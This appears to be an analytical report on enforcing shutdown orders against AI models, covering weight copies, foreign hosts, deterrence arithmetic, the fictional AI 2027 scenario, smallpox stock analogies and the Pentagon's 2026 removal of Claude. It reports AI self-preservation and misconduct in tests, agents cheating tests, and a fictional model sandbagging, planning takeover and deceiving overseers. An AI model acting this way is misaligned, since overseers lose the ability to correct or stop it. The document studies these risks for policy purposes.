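# State protection and foreign sheltering of AI models ordered shut down

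## What it means for a shutdown to hold

A shutdown order is a binding instruction from a public authority to stop offering, running or keeping an AI model. A government might issue one because a model helps people break into computer systems, because its developer broke the law, or because the model has acted against its own operators. The shutdown holds when everyone the authority meant to stop has stopped running the model. It can fail at home if the government with the power to enforce the order keeps the model for its military or intelligence services, or abroad if somebody outside that government's reach runs a copy.

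### Weights, copies and the states involved

A trained model is mostly a file containing its weights, so that file is most of what a shutdown order has to reach. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the publication of advanced models, describes weights as the numbers that capture what the model has learned. Training adjusts these numbers, which takes a very large amount of computing for a leading model. Running the model means using the finished weights on hardware to produce outputs, which takes far less. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware (usually servers holding eight or more AI chips, processors specialised for this work) can run the model without the developer's help. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft.

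The weights alone are not quite enough to run a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) says a user also needs the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), a full account of the model's architecture, and code that runs it. A developer that publishes an open-weight model supplies all of this with the weights, and anyone may download it. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer and its chosen cloud providers, and customers send requests over a network.

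A shutdown order against a closed model has to reach only a handful of known parties, while an order against an open-weight model has to reach everyone who downloaded it. Even an accidental release is hard to undo. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that Meta at first fought to take down model weights that had begun to spread, then a few months later released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The problem extends to capable models, since the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, with the gap shrinking.

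The home state is the state with legal power over the company that developed the model, so for Anthropic's Claude models it is the United States. A host is a state, company or group that runs a model after its shutdown elsewhere. Hosts can operate most easily in a safe haven, a jurisdiction that will not or cannot enforce another jurisdiction's ban. The host may be separate from the haven's government, as when a criminal group runs a model in a country whose police lack the means to find it.

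### Four degrees of shutdown

"Shutting down" a model can mean several things. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) objects to the image of a kill switch because it implies that stopping is a single act. When an AI system runs through cloud services, tools and many users, stopping it at one point may leave it running at another. This section distinguishes four degrees of shutdown.

| Degree | What stops | What can go on | Reversible? |
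|---|---|---|---|
| Access suspended | Use by some or all customers | Use inside the developer or the government | Yes, quickly |
| Product withdrawn from one market | Sales and service in one country or bloc | Service everywhere else | Yes, though customers may have left |
| All running stopped | Every use, including the developer's own and the home state's | Storage of the weights | Yes, while a copy survives |
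| All copies deleted | Running and storage | Nothing | No |

Anthropic suspended access to two Claude models in June 2026 on a US government directive, and Fortune (2026) reported its restoration on 1 July. Ordinary retirement can be just as reversible. Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make old models available again. It retired Claude Opus 3 under those commitments in January 2026.

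Deletion is the exception, because a developer that has deleted every copy cannot get the same weights back, although it could train a similar model at great expense. This is a reason for caution where the evidence against a model is disputed. Deletion also prevents investigators from examining the model to find out what went wrong. Keeping a stored copy lets the developer correct a mistaken shutdown, but somebody could steal that copy. Deletion also works only if every copy is found. If one survives, the order has achieved at best the third degree, and the shutdown lasts only until the holder of that copy finds hardware to run it on.

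### Three purposes

The most obvious reason to shut down a model is to end a harm. Whether a shutdown does so depends on how much the model still runs and who runs it. If the harm grows with the number of users, as with bad medical advice, stopping the model in its home market may remove most of the harm even if a few copies survive abroad. But when one user is enough to do the damage, as with a model that can break into a power grid's controls, a single remaining host may leave the danger almost unchanged. Even a shutdown that holds can fail to end the harm if customers move to a substitute model with the same fault.

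The threat of a shutdown can also be used to deter developers from misbehaving. The usual reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person offends when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. A developer tempted to release a model before finishing its safety tests would weigh the profit from an early release against the chance of losing the model and its revenue. The availability of rival models makes this threat stronger, because customers who switch may not come back.

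Milder degrees of shutdown leave a regulator with a harsher penalty to deter further violations. Stigler (1974) pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that if the law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, an assailant has no reason to stop short of murder. Similarly, if a regulator's only sanction were deletion, a developer that had already broken a small rule would have no reason to avoid breaking a more serious one.

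The third purpose is to deter the AI system itself. *Safety Cases* (2024), a survey of the arguments a developer could use to justify the safety of an AI system, includes incentive arguments. A system that would prefer to do something unacceptable may hold back if it is likely enough to be caught and shut down, much as drivers who would like to speed keep to the limit. "Prefer" here means only that the system behaves as if it were pursuing some outcomes over others, whether or not it experiences anything. The argument also assumes that the developer has secured the weights, so it does not address the possibility of a copy abroad.

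*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an imaginary system that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. As long as humans can still impose credible sanctions, the system does better by buying the zinc than by stealing it, so it obeys the law. This conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends mainly on sanctions remaining credible, and a shutdown that nobody expects to last is not a credible sanction.

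Experiments with present systems give this third purpose uneven support. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. Some models followed a rule whatever the penalty, while others weighed the penalty against other considerations. For the latter, stating a penalty could turn a prohibition into a trade-off. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) placed agents in a simulated society, where a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Its profile told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more of that conflict.

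The prospect of detection did not clearly help either. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, and told some of them that a human auditor would review every file change. The warning had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple testing. Adding one sentence that said the written specification took priority over the tests eliminated cheating in all 280 episodes. This is some evidence that instructions currently influence models more than threats do, though the tasks were small and the penalty for cheating was vague.

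The threat of shutdown deters only a system that has something to lose by it. Anthropic found that, in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence and resorted to misconduct when the scenario left it no other option. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the general case for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown still needs substantial extra assumptions and evidence. If that view is right, systems will be easier to switch off but harder to deter, because the disposition that makes the threat work also gives a system a reason to evade shutdown.

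### The expected cost of a threatened shutdown

Stigler's first approximation to the force of a threat is the probability of punishment times its size: a fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to an expected $100. For a shutdown, the probability has three parts:

expected cost = d × q × h × L

- d is the chance that somebody detects the misbehaviour.
- q is the chance that the home state, once it knows, stops all use of the model, including its own.
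- h is the chance that nobody abroad then runs the model.
- L is the loss that a complete shutdown would cause to the party under threat.

Suppose the probability is d = 0.9 that the misbehaviour is detected, q = 0.5 that the home state gives up the model, and h = 0.6 that no host will run it. The product is 0.27, so a threat to destroy everything at stake carries an expected loss of only 27% of L. These numbers are illustrative and describe no real model or state. In this example, perfect detection would raise the figure to just 30%, while certainty that the home state would give up the model would raise it to 54%, and certainty that no host would run it would raise it to 45%.

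In the formula, a proportional rise in L has the same effect as an equal proportional rise in any of the probabilities, but people may not respond that way. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe a change in the probability of punishment affects offending more than a change in its severity, though he found no prominent theory that explained why. If developers respond as other offenders do, making a shutdown more certain is worth more than the formula implies.

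### What a surviving copy is worth

A copy running abroad usually preserves only part of what was at stake, but the calculation so far has assumed that it cancels the whole loss. Suppose it preserves a share r. With probability h nobody runs the model and the loss is complete; with probability 1 − h somebody does, and the loss is 1 − r of the total. The average is h + (1 − h)(1 − r), or 1 − r(1 − h), which replaces h in the formula. With h = 0.6 and r = 0.3, this term is 0.88 instead of 0.6, and the expected loss rises from 27% of L to about 40%.

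The right value of r depends on who is being threatened. A developer earns nothing from a stolen copy, because its customers cannot lawfully pay for it and the host is unlikely to send royalties. For a developer, then, r is close to zero and the expected cost reaches 45% of L. If the copy were held by a licensed foreign partner that kept paying the developer, r would be higher.

A similar correction applies to protection at home, because a government that closes the commercial market but keeps the model for its own agencies still takes away most of the developer's income. If the government's contract were worth a fifth of what was at stake, and r were zero, the expected cost to the developer would be 81% of L. If the government spared the model altogether, the developer would lose nothing, as in the original formula.

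An AI system gains from a copy abroad only if the copy serves what the system values; money is irrelevant. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) shows how much this can vary. Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models on plain statements about what the word "I" refers to, then presented a proposal to end the model's process, delete its parameters and hand its work to a substitute. Versions trained to identify with their weights approved 74% of the time if the substitute was an identical deployment and 18% if it was an unrelated model. Versions trained to identify with the running instance approved 11% and 5% of the time. So r might be near 1 for a system that identifies with its weights and near zero for one that identifies with its running instance. Without this training, the models showed no attachment to copies, approving an identical substitute 47% of the time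 and an unrelated one 58%.

These were stated choices in hypothetical scenarios, so they are weak evidence of what a capable system would do with a real chance of escape. They do suggest that the host's conduct matters, since a system that values a certain goal would gain little from a copy that its host had retrained to pursue a different one.

Whether the expected cost is enough to deter depends on what the system stands to gain. In *Safety Cases*, U stands for how much the system values an outcome and P(caught) for the chance of catching it in time. The condition for good behaviour is:

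U(default) > U(unacceptable) × [1 − P(caught)] + U(caught) × P(caught)

Suppose the system values ordinary operation at 60, successful misconduct at 100 and a complete shutdown at 0. If every shutdown held, a detection rate above 40% would deter it. Now suppose that q = 0.5 and h = 0.6, and that the system values any surviving copy, at home or abroad, as much as its ordinary operation. Being caught is then worth 42 to it on average, and the detection rate has to exceed 69% to deter it. A system that valued success at 1,000 would be deterred only by a rate above 94%, even if every shutdown held, so the detection rate of 0.9 in the example would be too low.

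## Why a government may keep a model it has reason to stop

In the worked example, the step most likely to fail was the home state giving up its own use of a model once it knows the model has misbehaved, which has probability q. A government loses little by ordering a company to withdraw a product that only the public uses, but it loses more if its own analysts and cyber units use the model every day, and it may judge that loss to be worse than the danger of keeping the model.

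### Stopping now, phasing out or keeping

Suppose a defence ministry learns that a model it relies on may be unsafe, and that a replacement will take some months to install. It can stop at once and do without. It can phase the model out, which means using it until the replacement is ready, as the Pentagon set out to do with Claude in 2026. Or it can keep the model until the end of its planned service. Comparing these courses takes seven quantities, with all the costs in one unit, such as millions of dollars:

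- v is the security value the ministry loses in each month without the model.
- g is what a rival gains on it in each such month.
- D is the damage if the model causes a disaster.
- λ is the chance of that disaster in each month the model runs.
- M is the cost of switching to the replacement.
- T is the number of months needed to replace the model.
- N is the number of months of service the model has left.

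The expected costs are then:

stop now = (v + g)T + M

phase out = λDT + M

keep = λDN

A ministry that stops now goes without a model for T months and pays for the switch. One that phases out pays for the switch too, but carries the risk of disaster for T months instead of the loss of the model. T and M therefore drop out of the comparison between them, and stopping now beats phasing out when λD exceeds v + g. Phasing out beats keeping when λD(N − T) exceeds M, that is, when the risk avoided in the remaining months is worth more than the cost of switching. (The ministry will need a new model eventually, so M is best read as the extra cost of switching early.)

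In this example, v = 10, g = 5, D = 1000, M = 50, T = 7 and N = 24. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier example. The harm from a disaster equals 100 months of the model's security value.

| Monthly chance of disaster | Stop now | Phase out | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 155 | 64 | 48 |
| 0.5% | 155 | 85 | 120 |
| 2% | 155 | 190 | 480 |

Phasing out is cheapest when λ lies between about 0.29% and 1.5% a month, or roughly 3.5% and 17% a year. So a ministry could follow this reasoning without error and still keep a model that had a 3% chance each year of causing a disaster. (Multiplying λ by the number of months slightly overstates the risk. At 2% a month the chance of at least one disaster in two years is 38%, where the formula uses 48%, but the ranking stays the same.)

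If a court or legislature demands an immediate stop and the ministry must either comply or claim an exemption, stopping the model is better than keeping it only above about 0.65% a month. Between 0.29% and 0.65%, such an order would lead the ministry to seek an exemption for a model it would otherwise have phased out.

A good substitute greatly lowers the threshold for stopping. If another model already covers 80% of the work, and the rival's gain shrinks in the same proportion, v + g falls from 15 to 3 and the threshold for an immediate stop falls to 0.3%. Phasing the model out then makes sense at almost no level of risk. If there is no substitute but the rival stops its own model too, g is zero and the threshold falls only to 1%. With both, the ministry should stop at once whenever λ is above about 0.27%, and the switching cost is most of the remaining reason not to. Agencies therefore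 have a reason to build systems with low switching costs before they need to change models.

The choice also depends on how far ahead officials look. At a risk of 0.5% a month, phasing out costs 85 and keeping the model for two years costs 120. But if the ministry decides one year at a time, keeping the model for the coming year costs only 60, so it looks cheaper than phasing out. If the ministry makes the same choice a year later, it will have kept the model for two years, even though phasing it out at the start would have cost less. Delays in the replacement also favor keeping the model. If T grows from 7 months to 12, the monthly risk must be above 0.42%, instead of 0.29%, for the ministry to prefer phasing out.

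### The racing argument

People who think a shutdown would let a rival win put a far higher value on g. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, that China is still in the contest, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the US government published in July 2025, calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win.

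Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote both documents in *Against racing to AGI* and set out the assumptions behind them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Supporters of racing assume that someone can build AGI soon, and that a state with sole control of it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate everyone else. They also assume that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be. They conclude that a state should try to slow its competitors' AI work and avoid anything that slows its own leading work. This reasoning counts against shutting down the state's best model, because doing so would slow its own work.

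If each month without the model adds one percentage point to the chance of losing a contest valued at 10,000, g in the formula is 100 instead of 5. The threshold for stopping the model immediately then rises from 1.5% to 11% a month, and hardly any evidence short of a disaster would justify doing so. But the threshold for phasing it out stays at 0.29%, because the ministry always has a working model during a phase-out. A government that believes it is in such a contest therefore has a reason to keep a suspect model indefinitely only if the replacement would be weaker.

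Supporters of racing also argue that researchers may need highly capable systems, both as objects of study and as research assistants, to learn how to make such systems safe. On this view, stopping the most capable model would slow the work that could show whether it was dangerous.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a small lead may not be decisive. A state with AI at level 30 on some scale might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Large leads are also hard to keep. A rival can steal the leader's weights, train on its outputs or sabotage its data centres. AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and stopping a determined attack by a well-resourced state takes the fifth. If all this is right, a state loses less from a pause of a few months than the racing argument implies, and g is smaller.

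They also think that racing makes disaster more likely. They list five dangers: takeover by a misaligned system, misuse of an obedient one, preventive war, a build-up of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Getting AI systems to do what their designers intend would remove only the first. Preventive war, for instance, becomes more likely when a state expects its rival to gain the power to dominate it, even if the rival's AI is obedient.

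Much safety research is meant to find out whether a system has dangerous abilities or hidden aims. In their reply, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that learning that a system is unsafe achieves little if nobody can stop it. Speed makes this problem worse. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more capable one replaces it.

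Their last point is that no state is certain to race, and that a state that starts racing makes its opponents more likely to follow. They do not say what a state should do if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless, because they consider that unrealistic. In game theory terms, they see a stag hunt, where each side does best to cooperate if the other will, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. As evidence that no such race was under way in 2025, they cite the low level of government investment, the movement of staff between companies and countries, and the many leading models with published weights. Governments could change course quickly, however. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades Aschenbrenner's forecasts, recorded growing involvement by national security agencies but no formal government project to build AGI. It marked the forecast of a decisive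 advantage as pending.

Even if this reply is entirely right, the ministry still has a reason to keep its model. If g fell to zero, the threshold for stopping now would drop from 1.5% to 1%, because two thirds of the monthly loss in the example comes from v, the model's ordinary usefulness. An official can reject the whole idea of a race and still not want to lose a good tool for analysts. Arguments about danger may change the decision more. Doubling D halves both thresholds, while a higher λ leaves the thresholds unchanged but moves the ministry closer to or past them.

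### The committee's vote in *AI 2027*

So far λ has been a known number, but officials would have to guess it from incomplete evidence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional account of how that might go. An American company called OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a model, Agent-4, doing AI research at about 50 times human thinking speed. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

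Agent-3, an older model that helps monitor Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some alignment tasks. This is odd unless the copies without noise were deliberately underperforming. Tools that read the model's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Each anomaly could have an innocent explanation, but the safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and return to Agent-3 until the team knows more.

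The decision goes to an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead, unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a treaty at the last minute. They have a point about the lead, because OpenBrain's best model two months earlier was Agent-3, and going back to it would put the company roughly level with DeepCent. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

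At this point the story splits into two versions. Given the same evidence, the committee votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Two members changing sides would reverse the result.

Members can disagree that narrowly without anyone being careless. Suppose Agent-4 carries a 3% monthly chance of disaster if it is working against its owners and none if it is not. With the earlier figures, a member should vote to stop it now if they put the probability of disloyalty above 50%, to phase it out if they put it between about 10% and 50%, and to keep it if they put it lower. Members at 40% and 60% could read the same memo and vote differently. A member who held the racing view, with g at 100, would need a monthly risk of 11% before stopping at once, so they would vote against an immediate stop even if certain that Agent-4 was disloyal, since the risk would then be only 3%.

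After the vote to continue, the company applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the fault. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 then arranges for the committee to see reassuring evidence, and senior officials come to depend on it so heavily that losing it would feel disabling. When China, now three months behind, offers large concessions for a pause, the President refuses because the United States is winning. The story ends with no human civilisation left.

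The vote to slow down does not lead to an immediate shutdown either. OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4 used to coordinate, then brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated, frozen versions of the model about its past research, and the company shuts Agent-4 down only after the versions contradict one another. It then restarts older models. Its next system speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and the American lead disappears. The government restores the lead by raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from a fifth to half.

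The three-way choice left out the option of restricting a model while investigating it, which can be the best one. Suppose officials think the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3% a month. Without further evidence, stopping the model now gives the lowest expected loss, 155. If isolating the model for a month adds a loss of 15 and reveals the true risk, officials can stop the model if the risk is 3% (a loss of 155) and keep it if the risk is 0.1% (a loss of 24). The average loss, including the 15 for isolation, is about 105. The benefit depends on the test being informative, which is hard to guarantee with a model that may be able to deceive its examiners.

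The story is not evidence of how often officials would choose well, because its writers decided that Agent-4 was guilty and that the interrogation would work. They may also have made the committee's position harder than a real committee's would be. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario, notes that several American companies were close together at the start of 2026 and gives OpenBrain two domestic competitors only one month behind. A government in that position could stop one company's model and buy another's, if the second model did not share the fault.

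### The danger to the owner

A misbehaving model is likely to harm its owner before it harms anyone else. The owner gives it access to networks and secrets and a role in decisions, and any advantage over rivals lasts only as long as the owner controls the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this point to argue against the hope that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would give one state dominance. Such rapid improvement would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no state would hold the advantage. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has put Agent-4, the model under suspicion, in charge of the company's cybersecurity.

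If this is right, v may be negative. Suppose a loyal model is worth 10 a month to its owner, and a disloyal one does 20 a month in damage through bad advice and leaked secrets. If p is the probability that the model is disloyal, its average value is 10(1 − p) − 20p, which is zero at p = 1/3. When p is higher than that, the ministry loses by using the model even if no disaster happens, and fear of a rival becomes a reason to stop using it.

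This argument should persuade a government that suspects its model of working against it. The argument is weaker when other people bear the harm. If a model helps customers break into foreign companies' systems, or helps military users do things they should not, its owner may suffer little. A ministry that counted only half of the harm, D, because the other half fell on foreigners, would phase the model out only once the risk passed 0.59% a month, and would stop it at once only if the risk passed 3% a month.

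The same skill can also make a model both useful and dangerous. A cyber agency values a model that is good at breaking into computers, but that skill makes the model a hazard if it escapes or changes hands. Doubling both D and v in the example lowers the threshold for stopping now only from 1.5% to 1.25%, so a government has almost as much reason to keep the more dangerous model.

Foreseeing the problem is not enough either. In *AI 2027*, intelligence officials worry in August 2027 that a rogue AI might escape and seek protection from a foreign adversary. They agree with the AI company OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for any data centre where someone detects anything suspicious. Two months later there is plenty of suspicious evidence, but the company depends so heavily on Agent-4 that people debate whether to shut it down.

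### Smallpox stocks and chemical weapons

States have faced this choice before with variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state centre in the Novosibirsk region, still hold the last authorised stocks of the virus. According to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, the WHO planned to dispose of both stocks in 1993 and then delayed under pressure from the United States and other developed countries.

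In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states take decisions, set June 1999 as the new date for destroying the smallpox virus stocks. It has postponed their destruction ever since. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that the Assembly reaffirmed in 1999 and 2011 that the stocks should be destroyed. In 2011 it left the date to be set by consensus once crucial research allowed. Dawn described a stormy debate in which Russia and the United States wanted to preserve the virus and others wanted it destroyed. In 2016 the Assembly put the question off to 2019.

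WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* page states that in the latest decision, in 2024, the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus and plans a review by 2029. WHO's *Progress reports* for the 2025 Assembly describe the outcome more weakly, stating that member states noted the benefits of the research for mpox, a related disease, and said that work on countermeasures should continue.

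The scientific case for keeping the virus has changed. By 2018 most of WHO's advisers thought new vaccines no longer required live virus beyond the studies already approved, and they were divided about diagnostic tests. Most still thought antiviral drugs required it. The United States had approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, that July, and the advisers wanted a second that worked differently. Russia approved another drug, NIOCH-14, in 2022, and in 2024 the advisers recommended developing more, after doctors had seen rare cases of resistance to tecovirimat. Each request may have been sound. But the stocks were to be destroyed when the research was finished, and the laboratories that held them did the research. Because there was always more research to do, T in the formula kept growing.

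By contrast, states have destroyed all the chemical weapons they declared. The OPCW (2023), which inspects compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed that the United States, the last state to finish, destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile on 7 July 2023. Inspectors had by then verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes since the treaty took effect in 1997. This covers only declared weapons. Four countries were still outside the treaty, and the OPCW warned of recent uses of toxic chemicals as weapons.

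The American chemical weapons and the variola stocks differed in military usefulness. The chemical weapons were ageing, and Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to replace them. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Offers Cut in Chemical Arms* reported that the old gases would be replaced by 1997 with a smaller stock of binary weapons, whose two components become lethal only when they mix on the way to the target. By the time the United States finished destroying the stockpile, its government was calling it obsolete, according to VOA. The variola stocks have no acknowledged military use, but they have a defensive use in testing drugs and vaccines in case someone else releases the virus, which will last as long as anyone fears a hidden stock.

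The two superpowers could also offer each other matching cuts. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed cutting the American chemical arsenal by 80% if the Soviet Union came down to the same level, and in 1990 the two countries agreed to stop production and make deep cuts. Talks on a worldwide ban made little progress while Washington wanted an exception for itself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wiping the Slate Clean*, the United States offended other countries by reserving the right, for some 20 months, to keep 2% of its weapons until every other signatory had destroyed theirs.

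Bush (1991), in *Statement on Chemical Weapons*, gave up the 2% exception and committed the United States unconditionally to destroying all its stocks within ten years of the treaty taking effect. He also proposed that treaty members refuse to trade in related materials with countries that stayed out. The 2% exception resembles a shutdown order that exempts the home state's own military. Such an exemption may seem small to the government that wants it, but it gives every other state a reason to hold back. With smallpox, the countries that want destruction have no stocks to give up, and the two that have stocks want to keep them.

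Inspections of chemical weapons and smallpox virus also differed. The 1990 agreement let the United States and the Soviet Union send inspectors to watch each other destroy chemical weapons, and the OPCW later did this for all its members. WHO inspects the two smallpox laboratories about every two years to check that the virus is safe and secure. The most recent inspections were of VECTOR in November 2025 and the CDC in April and May 2026, according to WHO's *Smallpox* page. Its inspectors could also watch the laboratories destroy the virus, and WHO staff witnessed the destruction of variola DNA fragments in South Africa in 2014.

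But witnesses cannot show that no other copy exists. Later in 2014 someone found 16 forgotten vials in another American facility, and six of them held live variola. A dangerous quantity of virus fits in a vial, so it is easier to hide than a chemical arsenal that matters in war, which weighs many tonnes. Scientists may also be able to make the virus again. By 2016 a team had built horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA. WHO's recommendations prohibit attempts to produce live variola from DNA and bar laboratories outside the two repositories from holding more than 20% of the genome.

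The long delay in destroying the smallpox stocks has given governments a new reason to keep them: they may need the virus to prepare for a synthetic one. Destroying the stocks soon after 1980 might have prevented the risk of a synthetic virus. *Smallpox eradication*, a commentary by the People's Health Movement, which wants the stocks destroyed, contends that destruction in 1996 would have prevented it because nobody had yet sequenced the virus, but researchers had published a complete variola genome by 1994.

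Model weights are more like the smallpox virus than the chemical arsenal. They are easy to hide and copy, a developer that has deleted them can train something similar, and a government can say that it needs a dangerous model to defend itself against other people's models. A leading model is also far more useful day to day than either the virus or the arsenal. The hopeful difference is that rival states have models of their own, so each has something to give up in return. Even then, a phase-out may run late. Bush's ten-year timetable for chemical weapons, counted from 1997, ended in 2007, and the United States needed another 16 years. If two states will not agree to delete a model, they may still accept something like the smallpox arrangement, with a few named holders, approved uses and regular inspections.

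## How long the Pentagon took to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon six months to do so. On 5 October a Pentagon official said the department had stopped. The 220 days between the two dates are a rare measurement of how long a military takes to stop using an AI model it relies on, and are close to the seven months the earlier example assumed for T.

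### The dispute over two uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. That November, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, whose software the military uses to analyse intelligence, agreed to bring Claude onto classified systems, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish account of BBC reporting. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) reported that no other AI company had clearance for such systems until Elon Musk's xAI made a deal with the Pentagon.

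The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over restrictions on military use of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic removed most of them but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

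Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law was not written for what AI can do with personal data. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) points out that the Pentagon can already collect data such as social media posts and concealed carry permits, and that AI could make that power far more intrusive. The department said it did not intend to do either of the things Anthropic wanted to rule out, but it objected to a supplier having any say in the matter. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) defends that position, arguing that commanders cannot be sure what they can rely on when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over its lawful uses.

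On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label usually kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

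### An immediate stop with an exception

After Anthropic refused, Trump wrote that the government did not need its technology and that agencies must stop using it immediately, but he gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) noted that the technology was already embedded in military platforms.

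Civilian agencies acted within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of that week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude and told staff to identify what depended on it and what could replace it. These agencies and the Pentagon were responding to the same order, so the gap between a week and seven months roughly indicates how much more the military had built around the model.

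A few hours after the order, American forces used Claude in a major air attack on Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Engadget's *The US reportedly used Anthropic's AI for its attack on Iran*. The Journal also reported that replacing Claude would take months. Capital Brief, relaying the Washington Post, reported that Claude was used in the campaign as part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that draws on classified data to identify and rank targets. The six-month exception allowed this use, so the military was not defying the President, but an immediate stop would have interrupted Claude's use in an active campaign.

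Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, quotes the Palantir technology chief's claim that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming eight-hour days and five-day weeks, that cuts 4,000 hours of work to four. This is a supplier's estimate for AI in general, so it gives little indication of how much would be lost by swapping one model for another.

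Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told all its branches to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days, by 1 September. Some branches moved early. According to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven.

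Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March the district court in California temporarily blocked the February orders and one of the designations, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to keeping courts out of military AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses. The deadline therefore had less legal force after March than its wording implied, but the Pentagon kept removing Claude.

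That same month, the National Security Agency (NSA), which the Pentagon oversees, was using a new Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop*. One of them said it was also used more widely in the department. Mythos was then Anthropic's most powerful model. The company had limited it to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's ability to attack computer systems too dangerous for general release. Other organisations with access mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

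The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to reconcile with the ban than Claude's use over Iran. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so the NSA cannot have been keeping an old system running until a replacement arrived. It acquired the product while the Pentagon, its parent department, was describing Anthropic in court as a threat.

### Conflicting accounts of the end

In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September it was close to finishing the replacement, according to an estimate by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, reported in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). His account differs from what former officials and contractors told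 the BBC.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Account |
|---|---|---|
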